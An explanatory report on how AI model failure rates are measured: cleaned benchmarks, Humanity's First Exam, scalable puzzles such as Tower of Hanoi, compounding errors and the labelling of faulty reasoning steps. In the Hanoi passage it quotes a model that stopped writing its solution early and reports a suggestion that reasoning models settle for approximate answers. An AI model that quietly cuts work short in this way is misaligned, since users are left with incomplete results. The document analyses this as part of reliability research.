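Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark, except the three simplest arithmetic sets. On the 274 clean GSM8K items, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made the fewest errors, with one each, and Mistral Small made 19. In one Winograd item, someone who can't find a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

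The models had different weaknesses. On the cleaned SQuAD 2.0, o3-mini failed 35 of 164 items, although it was among the best at maths. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, failed five. A buyer who used maths scores to choose a model for reading documents could have chosen badly.

Removing the faulty questions let Vendrow and colleagues look for patterns in the remaining errors. One question gave a passage of history and asked which of two events happened second. Some models worked out the order correctly and then named the first event. The researchers generated more questions of this form, and three models failed over 85% of them, while others had no trouble.

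Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a second pattern, rounding up answers that were already whole numbers. In one question, a school has 67 classrooms of 66 students each, and a bus seats six. The model correctly calculated 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, then rounded up to 738, giving the reason that one can't have a fraction of a bus. It did this more often when the answer had few divisors, and on 20% of new questions whose answer was a prime number. The same version of the model had failed only five of the 274 clean GSM8K items, or 1.8%. Someone who used it to plan bus trips could have seen a much higher failure rate than that.

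These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. The method also has two limits that would apply to newer models. The first is that the test sets are small. If a model makes no errors on the 100 items of SingleEq, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Vendrow and colleagues hope for something like the "five nines" standard in computing, 99.999% uptime, but a model would have to answer about 300,000 items without an error to support that figure.

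The second limit is that cleaning removes ambiguous and contradictory questions. This is necessary for deciding whether the model or the question caused an error, but it means the failure rate applies only to well-posed questions. A platinum benchmark cannot detect an assistant that answers the question about the cows with a confident number, even though that answer would be no help to a farmer.

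### Humanity's First Exam

The platinum sets reuse public questions that models may have seen in training. Google DeepMind wrote new questions for Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions that Kelly (2026) announced on 24 November in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, hosts a public leaderboard for the exam. The exam's name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions.

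Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, explain how they built it. They began with widely shared social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. From these, public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams, they assembled 500 trial questions and sorted them into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. They then wrote new "seed" questions for each ability. A seed had to meet three requirements:

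- It tests one ability only.
- At least one model on a panel of five gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.
- It is simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

This produced 321 seeds. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all, covering 20 of the 23 abilities. Each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

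Faisal reports that the main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right (four attempts at each of the four questions). Each model answered every question six times, without web search or code, so the score presumably estimates how often four attempts would all succeed.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Family pass^4 was 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest model.

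The researchers also report a "Family Reliability Gap", the difference between family pass^4 and family pass@4. Family pass@4 credits a model for succeeding at least once, and all twelve models in the paper's main comparison scored between 98.5% and 100% on it. Because these scores are so close, the gap adds little information beyond family pass^4.

News reports have misread the main score. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, writes that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions. That is the share of families in which the model gets at least one of the 16 answers wrong. It fails 2.2% of individual attempts, or about one in 45.

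The two figures also show that the failures are clustered. If Astra's 2.2% failure rate were spread randomly across the questions, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score of 92.4% would be consistent with failing about 30% of attempts in roughly ten families and none in the others.

Even a careful person would get some of these "easy" questions wrong, although the researchers selected them in a way that favored people. They kept seeds that people tended to solve and that some model had failed. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters solved each seed in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models scored.

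### Errors in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. These include misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%), according to the technical report cited in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

Part of this concentration comes from the exam's mix of questions. Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so questions with images would account for most errors even if models handled pictures and text equally well. The models' failure rate was still at least twice as high on questions with images as on text-only ones, which is a real weakness, though smaller than the 73% figure suggests.

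Errors on visual questions may not be failures of reasoning. A model that detects five mugs in a picture of four, then correctly counts the five it detected, has misread the picture. Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols, as expected if the error happens before the reasoning starts.

The exam has few question families on reasoning in the narrower sense, with three on basic arithmetic, four on common sense and everyday physics, two on cause and effect, and none on analogies. It has 13 on following strict instructions. This imbalance may be partly due to the requirement that a model must have failed each seed, which would have excluded simple sums if the panel made no mistakes on them.

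### Choosing questions because models fail them

Because of that requirement, the exam's failure rate is not the failure rate on easy questions in general. The size of the difference depends on how failures are distributed.

Suppose models fail 1% of attempts on a set of 1,000 easy questions. Five models try each question four times, and the researchers keep every question with at least one failure in the 20 attempts. If every question has the same 1% chance of failure, they will keep about 180 questions by luck, and models that try those again will still fail 1% of the time. If instead models never fail 950 of the questions and fail the other 50 in one of every five attempts, the researchers will keep nearly all of the 50 and none of the rest. Models will then fail 20% of attempts on the benchmark, although they fail 1% on the full set.

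Astra's clustered failures suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. The distortion may be milder for today's leading models than in the example, for two reasons. They are newer than the models on the panel, so the selection affects them only where they share the older models' weaknesses. Some seeds may also have been selected solely because Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, failed them.

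The selection could also affect the ranking. Two of the five panel models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that Google's and Anthropic's models tend to fail had more chances to be included. OpenAI's models rank first and second. They may simply be better, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks third despite the two Google models on the panel. The researchers could check for this effect by ranking the models separately on the seeds that each panel member failed.

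Choosing questions that models fail also raises the share of label errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model solves 90% of the other 980. Deleting every question where the model's answer matches the key leaves 98 sound questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, since a model will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 17%.

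Something like this may have happened to Humanity's Last Exam. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that its makers removed any question a model answered correctly during testing. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. Artificial Analysis now treats the original version as legacy and uses HLE-Diamond instead.

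Vendrow and colleagues used the same effect for the opposite purpose. They used the models' failures to find suspect items, then had people read those items. Humanity's First Exam's human raters give it some protection against wrong answers in its key, because a wrong answer to a seed question could survive only if at least three of four people independently gave it too.

### What a buyer can learn from the exam

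The exam is better suited to comparing models than to predicting how often one will fail. Of its 544 questions, 432 are private, which limits contamination, and the repeated attempts separate models that look almost the same on a single try. Small differences in rank still mean little, because with only 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Rojas adds that the results depend on how much computation each model uses per answer, so buyers should check that the leaderboard's settings match the ones they would use.

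Google DeepMind is running a competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. Winning entries may go into later versions of the benchmark. If new questions replace those that models have learned to solve, scores could stay flat while the models improve, so comparisons over time need care.

The kinds of error are probably more useful to a buyer than the overall score. A company that wants a model to count stock in photographs or trace a route on a plan has good reason to keep a person checking the results, and little reason to expect a higher reasoning setting to fix the errors. A law firm that works only with text can learn little from a score in which more than half of the questions involve pictures. Either buyer can download the 112 public questions, pick the kinds that resemble its own work, and run them several times with its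 own settings. Because the questions come from only 28 families, they can reveal a weakness but can't measure how often it will appear.

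## Testing with puzzles of rising difficulty

With puzzles whose size can be adjusted, a researcher can raise the difficulty one step at a time to find where a model begins to fail. A fixed set of questions gives one score for items of mixed difficulty. Programs can also generate as many puzzles as the researcher wants and check the answers, whereas people can write and check only a limited number of questions.

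*ZebraLogic* (2025) tests models on 1,000 logic-grid puzzles of rising difficulty, also known as Einstein's riddles. Several people live in a row of houses, each with a different name, drink, pet and so on, and clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the cat owner" leave only one possible arrangement. A puzzle's size depends on the number of houses and the number of features. There are N! ways to assign one feature to N houses (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so M features allow (N!)ᴹ arrangements before the clues are applied. Two houses with two features give four arrangements, and six houses with six features give about 10¹⁷.

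Accuracy on ZebraLogic fell steeply as the puzzles grew. Larger models and repeated attempts recovered little of the loss, while longer reasoning with backtracking recovered much more. *Logic.py* (2025) has the model translate the clues of the same puzzles into code, which a constraint solver then uses to find an arrangement that satisfies every clue. This tests whether the model understands the clues, but not whether it can search for the answer itself. The dispute over a study from Apple raised a central question about whether a test should allow such help.

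### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles and a simulator that checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
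| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks into a given arrangement | Depends on the arrangement |

The tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also included o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

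On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and in Tower of Hanoi the fall began at seven or eight discs. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of failure, even though most were far below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference in Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

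Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his *Communications of the ACM* article "A Knockout Blow for LLMs", took the result as further evidence that language models cannot reason reliably beyond their training data.

### Impossible puzzles, output limits and programs

Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus. Its clearest point is that Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs in River Crossing, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a two-seat boat can carry at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat at most five, and a four-seat boat any number. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the analysis to five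 pairs or fewer, and pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable, so removing the unsolvable puzzles did not raise the size at which models failed.

Lawsen also argued that the token limit was too small for the larger puzzles. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens hold 6,400 moves, enough for 12 discs (4,095 moves) but not for 13 (8,191). Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 discs. However, eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit. Lawsen says they chose to stop. One model's output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

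The failed attempts that Shojaee and colleagues examined typically contained an illegal move, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 with ten. A model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. An explanation from the economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, fits these errors better. He suggested that developers train reasoning models to give an approximate answer when a full solution would take too much effort. If he is right, the same model should make fewer early mistakes when its provider allows it more computation.

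Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. In a small number of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. The program is the better method for a user who needs the list of moves, but success at writing it is weaker evidence that a model will be reliable at work no short program can do, such as applying a policy to a long series of letters.

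### How a small constant error produces a steep fall

Tower of Hanoi with ten discs needs 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, makes errors independently and never corrects them, it solves the puzzle in about 36% of attempts (0.999¹⁰²³). The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of discs and per-move accuracies.

| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
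|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | Almost 0 | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. None of these hypothetical models changes its behaviour as the puzzle grows, yet the first two columns of percentages look like a collapse. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes this task ten times as long, but adds only three or four discs to the puzzle.

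DeepSeek-R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs and in almost none with nine. Eight discs require 255 moves and nine require 511. If the chance of an error on each move stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 18.2% to 3.3%, and all of 25 attempts with nine discs would fail about 43% of the time. These figures alone are therefore not enough to tell whether accuracy per move collapsed at nine discs or the same error rate compounded over more moves.

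Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by setting R1's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. R1 still failed, starting with a puzzle one disc smaller than before. But the most probable token can be wrong, so the model can still slip at temperature zero. Hanoi also has only one standard puzzle of each size, so the 25 attempts at temperature zero are nearly identical, and accuracy is likely to drop straight from 100% to zero.

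The position of the first mistake is more informative. If the error rate per move were constant, a model would be as likely to get past move 50 with 12 discs as with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs but after move 100 with ten, which suggests that it behaved differently on the larger puzzle. But chance can also produce such a difference. At an error rate of 1% per move, about 40% of attempts fail within 50 moves and 37% get past move 100. A convincing comparison needs averages over many attempts.

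Accuracy at different puzzle lengths can also show whether models make more errors per step as puzzles get longer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested exact step-by-step tracking in *When extended reasoning fails*. Accuracy was 78% at ten steps, 34% at 30 and under 10% at 50. If the error rate per step had stayed constant, accuracy would have been 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50. The average error rate per step instead rose from about 2.5% at ten steps to at least 4.5% at 50, though this could be because the longer puzzles contained harder steps.

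Sinha and colleagues found one reason the error rate can rise. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier totals, models without reasoning made more mistakes later. Recent reasoning models did not have this weakness.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) proposes a different mechanism. At each step, a model must pick out the few earlier tokens that matter, and it does so with small errors. These errors add up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once they cross a threshold. In the simplest case, where a model can go wrong in two "directions", its accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where r measures the noise. If a model correctly completes half of all 100-step tasks, this formula gives 94% accuracy at 50 steps and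 16% at 200, while a constant, independent error rate per step gives 71% and 25%.

The general version of the formula closely fitted most results from about 200,000 prompts, covering eight tasks and three models. One task was Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied, and Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated small errors explain the models' collapse on it better than a failure of reasoning does. A variant that assumed uncorrelated errors fitted about as well, so the results support error accumulation in general more than the exact mechanism. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. It did fit when the prompt forced the model to use one method throughout, so the model had probably been switching methods.

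Compounding doesn't explain why reasoning models wrote less on harder puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5, though not on every type of puzzle. On Galaxies puzzles, GPT-5's average output fell from about 21,000 tokens at the easy level to 5,400 at the hard level, where it solved none of the five puzzles. On Keen puzzles, it wrote 40,000 tokens at the hard level and also solved none. Shorter output may be a sign that a model has stopped working towards a solution, but models can also fail without writing less.

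### Models of 2026

The newest models solve much harder puzzles than earlier ones did. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the 200 puzzles in each of three sets: extreme Sudokus, hard "Snowflake" puzzles and hard mazes. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tried the first 50 puzzles in each set. Both solved every Snowflake puzzle and 26% of the mazes. Opus solved 54% of the Sudokus, and Astra solved 68%.

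Output limits still distort such figures. Opus reached its token limit on 14 of the Sudokus, and Astra's provider returned an error on six. Leaving out those attempts raises Opus's score to 75% (27 of 36) and Astra's to 77% (34 of 44), which narrows the gap between them from 14 points to two. The adjusted scores may overstate both models' ability, because the unfinished puzzles were probably among the hardest. A missing answer is also useless to a customer, though it is easier to notice than a wrong one.

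Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested somewhat older models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro coped with River Crossing at every level, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi. Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt fall in performance as a sign of pattern matching, because they think genuine reasoning should decline gradually. However, their own formula for compounding errors predicts an abrupt fall without assuming pattern matching. Their published checking program for Checker Jumping is also too lenient, because it accepts a jump over any checker, while the rules allow only jumps over the opposite colour.

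Some models lose little accuracy as problems get harder. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 remained almost perfect on the longest problems, while GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40%. So even if one model's accuracy falls at a particular problem size, a newer model's may not.

### When steps can be checked and corrected

The compounding calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the whole task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a wrong answer can be outvoted. It solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and did not need a reasoning model to do so. The system makes a fresh request for each move and repeats it until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the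 same mistake when it is wrong, the correct answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With 99% accuracy and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. The system also discards badly formatted replies, which often contain other errors.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this holds for Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping, even with the best strategy in the prompt. Using step-by-step voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of attempts with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. Its mistakes clustered on a few moves where it had to copy a long row of identical letters and often added one too many. Different models made mistakes on different moves. When the system also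 had GPT-5.2 plan eight moves ahead and compared overlapping plans, it succeeded in 100% of attempts with 13 to 16 checkers and 80% with 17.

In real work, people catch many errors before a task is finished. Software developers run tests, for example, and accountants compare totals. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps will fail 63% of 100-step tasks if nobody checks its work, but about 10% if checks catch nine in ten errors in time to fix them. Puzzle results measured without checks would greatly overstate the failure rate in checked work. Checks must detect the kinds of errors the model makes, however, and asking the same model again will not expose a mistake it makes every time. Tests of agents come closer to real working conditions because agents can see the results of their actions.

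Puzzle curves are also an unreliable guide to which model to buy. Among the models that Utsho and colleagues tested, GPT-5 Pro did best on logical formulas, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level of a water-pouring puzzle, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. Because the best model changed from one puzzle to the next, a ranking on any one of them is weak evidence of how well the models would handle invoices or patient records.

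## Checking the written steps and sorting the errors

Most benchmarks compare only a model's final answer with an answer key, so they give credit for correct answers reached through wrong steps. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out both twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4 when the answer is 1/2. A benchmark that contained only the first fraction would not reveal that the method is faulty.

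Language models make this kind of mistake too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics question that asked, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. A model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about an amplitude, which is a different quantity.

Developers also want to know what kind of error a model makes, because slips in arithmetic, gaps in knowledge and bad inferences need different remedies. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing the errors helps a model correct them. They took 877 solutions that a panel of judge models had found faulty, all to competition problems, and had the model that wrote them try again. Its new answers were right 71.2% of the time when it was told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2%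 when it was also given a description of each fault and its severity.

### Labelling the wrong steps

A step-level suite is a collection of written solutions in which people have marked the errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to maths problems ranging from school to Olympiad level. A language model divided each solution into steps of similar size, and people with doctoral-level training in maths looked for the first wrong one. One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The first two steps of the solution correctly reduce 568° to 208°. The third assumes that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), but the two have opposite signs, so the annotators marked that step as the first error.

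The experts marked only the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. If one step gives x = 2 instead of 3, the next may apply correct algebra to the wrong value. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three experts agreed, about 30% of the total. The benchmark may therefore lack the errors that are hardest to locate.

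ProcessBench tests how well models check solutions rather than how well they solve problems. The model reads a solution and either identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of its accuracy on faulty solutions (a) and its accuracy on sound ones (b). A model that accepts every solution has a = 0 and scores 0. A score of 80% does not mean that the model's own reasoning fails 20% of the time.

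*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used harder material, 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. As a checker, GPT-5 scored 85.8 on individual steps, 89.5 on whole solutions and 69.7 on naming the first error. A specialized step checker that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on naming the first error. Weak checkers accepted almost every step. Judging from its published scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones.

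When Wang and colleagues tested newer models on the individual steps, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the faulty ones. Three copies of an open model that pooled their findings did better than Opus and Gemini, and cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to science and logic with 3,595 labelled solutions. The table gives the paper's scores for identifying the first wrong step.

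| Checker | ProcessBench (maths) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialized step checker | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |

All of them did much worse outside maths, though mistakes in the labels may be part of the reason. On the faulty LSR-Ben solutions, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning flagged an earlier step than the annotators did in 42% of cases. The model may be too strict, or the annotators may have missed real errors. Someone would have to reread those steps to find out.

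Checkers also struggle with the long records that agents produce. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the best of six leading models found the exact step where a run went wrong in 63.2% of short science tasks, but in at most 26.8% of long software tasks.

LSR-Ben's annotators also labeled each error by type. In chemistry 47% of the errors were miscalculations, in biology 44% were mistakes in background knowledge, and in every logic category more than 80% were bad inferences. Two models can therefore appear to fail in different ways just because they answered different mixes of questions.

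### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

ProcessBench contains math solutions written by open models from 2024. Among the solutions that reached the right answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K's school problems, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. An earlier study found a gap of about 16 points between right answers and right reasoning, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that this gap shrinks for the best and largest models.

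*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) gives counts for four more open models. A judge model found an error in 231 of the 2,052 solutions that reached the right answer, or 11%. In a trial on ProcessBench items, the same judge had wrongly flagged 3 of 100 sound solutions. At that rate, about a quarter of the 231 would be false alarms.

Many of the errors are also harmless. Yeadon and colleagues studied 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that could not change the answer. Only the other two lacked a valid argument for their answer. *ReasoningFlow*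 (2026) likewise finds that most errors in written reasoning are not used to derive the final answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems, about 89% of errors were unused.

Someone who needs only the answer would therefore have been misled about the reasoning in two of 154 cases, with no practical harm. But a student or engineer who planned to reuse the written steps would have reason to care about all 24.

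### Proofs

A proof has no final number to check, so only its steps can be checked. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems: 52 from junior secondary school, 88 from senior secondary school and 60 from university. Each model had one attempt per problem. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each proof for ten kinds of error, such as circular reasoning or a missing case, and could mark several in the same proof. A proof passed only if the judge found no errors.

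The pass rates ranged from 14% to 59.5%, but they depended heavily on the judge. The table shows the percentage of proofs that passed under each of three judges for six of the ten models.

| Model | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: DeepSeek-R1 | Judge: Doubao 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 59.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 37.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| o3 | 32.5 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
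| o4-mini | 21.0 | 33.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| o1 | 14.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |

Depending on the judge, o3 failed 67.5% or 36.5% of the problems. The ranking of the ten models varied less, with the top six keeping their order under all three judges. Only the bottom four, whose scores from Gemini were within a point of each other, changed places. These models date from 2025, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current models, but the same problem can affect any failure rate that depends on a judge model.

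People checked 240 of the proofs, and their verdicts closely matched Gemini's (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they only passed or failed each proof and did not check the kinds of error. Invalid deductions, unstated assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs were the most common errors for every model. Gemini sometimes called a proof incomplete because it used a correct but unfamiliar theorem, so the number of incomplete proofs partly reflects how strict Gemini was.

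Guo and colleagues contrast the low pass rates with the same models' high scores on competitions that ask for a numerical answer. But the problems are different, and the researchers made the geometry problems harder by barring the models from using coordinates. The study doesn't show how many right answers in those competitions came from faulty steps. Warning the models about common kinds of error helped little. The best warning raised o4-mini's pass rate from 21% to 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 problems.

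### One failure, several labels

People agree much more readily that an answer is wrong than on where or how it went wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right, 86% on whether the solution contained an error, and 43% on the exact step where the error occurred. The annotators also labelled the kind of error, but about three-quarters of those labels fell into two categories, and the researchers dropped the question. Zheng and colleagues considered classifying errors intractable, so they didn't ask annotators to do it.

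Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, set out to compare how twelve models fail at school maths problems in eleven languages, but ended up studying how such failures are sorted. The analysis covers 2,316 records, 1,546 of them failures. Their variety is limited because they come from eight basic problems with different numbers and translations.

Claude Sonnet 5 served as a fixed "inspector". It read each question, the reference answer and the model's response, and quoted any evidence for three kinds of failure. In "compositional collapse", the response identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right and a later error spreads through the rest. In "format instability", the response breaks a required layout. Failures with no such evidence went into a fourth category, "mismodeling".

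These definitions overlap. If a model notes that a rate changes halfway through and then ignores the change, the failure fits both collapse and drift. Half of the failures (775) had evidence for more than one kind, and 761 of those fitted exactly these two. Beesetty's program gave each failure a single label by testing for the kinds in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Across the six possible orders, collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of failures. It was the most common kind in three of the orders, and drift was the most common in the other three.

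The order also changes how the models compare. The table gives the share of each model's failures labelled as collapse. The figures marked "about" come from subtracting the share of failures that fitted more than one kind. These figures are nearly exact because almost all of those failures fitted both collapse and drift.

| Model | Collapse tested first | Drift tested first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | about 11% |
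| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 51.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | about 36% |
| Neural-Chat-7b | 90.2% | about 18% |

Of the twelve models, Neural-Chat-7b has the highest share of collapse in one order and the second lowest in the other, and Claude Sonnet 5 has the reverse. Sonnet also inspected its own answers, and Beesetty could not determine whether its failures really overlapped less or it labelled them differently.

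### Agreement beyond chance

To check the inspector, native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the responses. They judged 142 wrong and, for each of these, said whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The table compares their answers with the inspector's.

| | Native speaker: collapse | Native speaker: not collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 |
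| Inspector: not collapse | 14 | 34 |

The inspector and the native speakers agreed on 72 of the 142 responses, or 50.7%. The inspector chose collapse 66.2% of the time and the native speakers 36.6%. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have both chosen it in 24.2% of cases (0.662 × 0.366) and both rejected it in 21.4% (0.338 × 0.634), for a total chance agreement of 45.7% when added before rounding.

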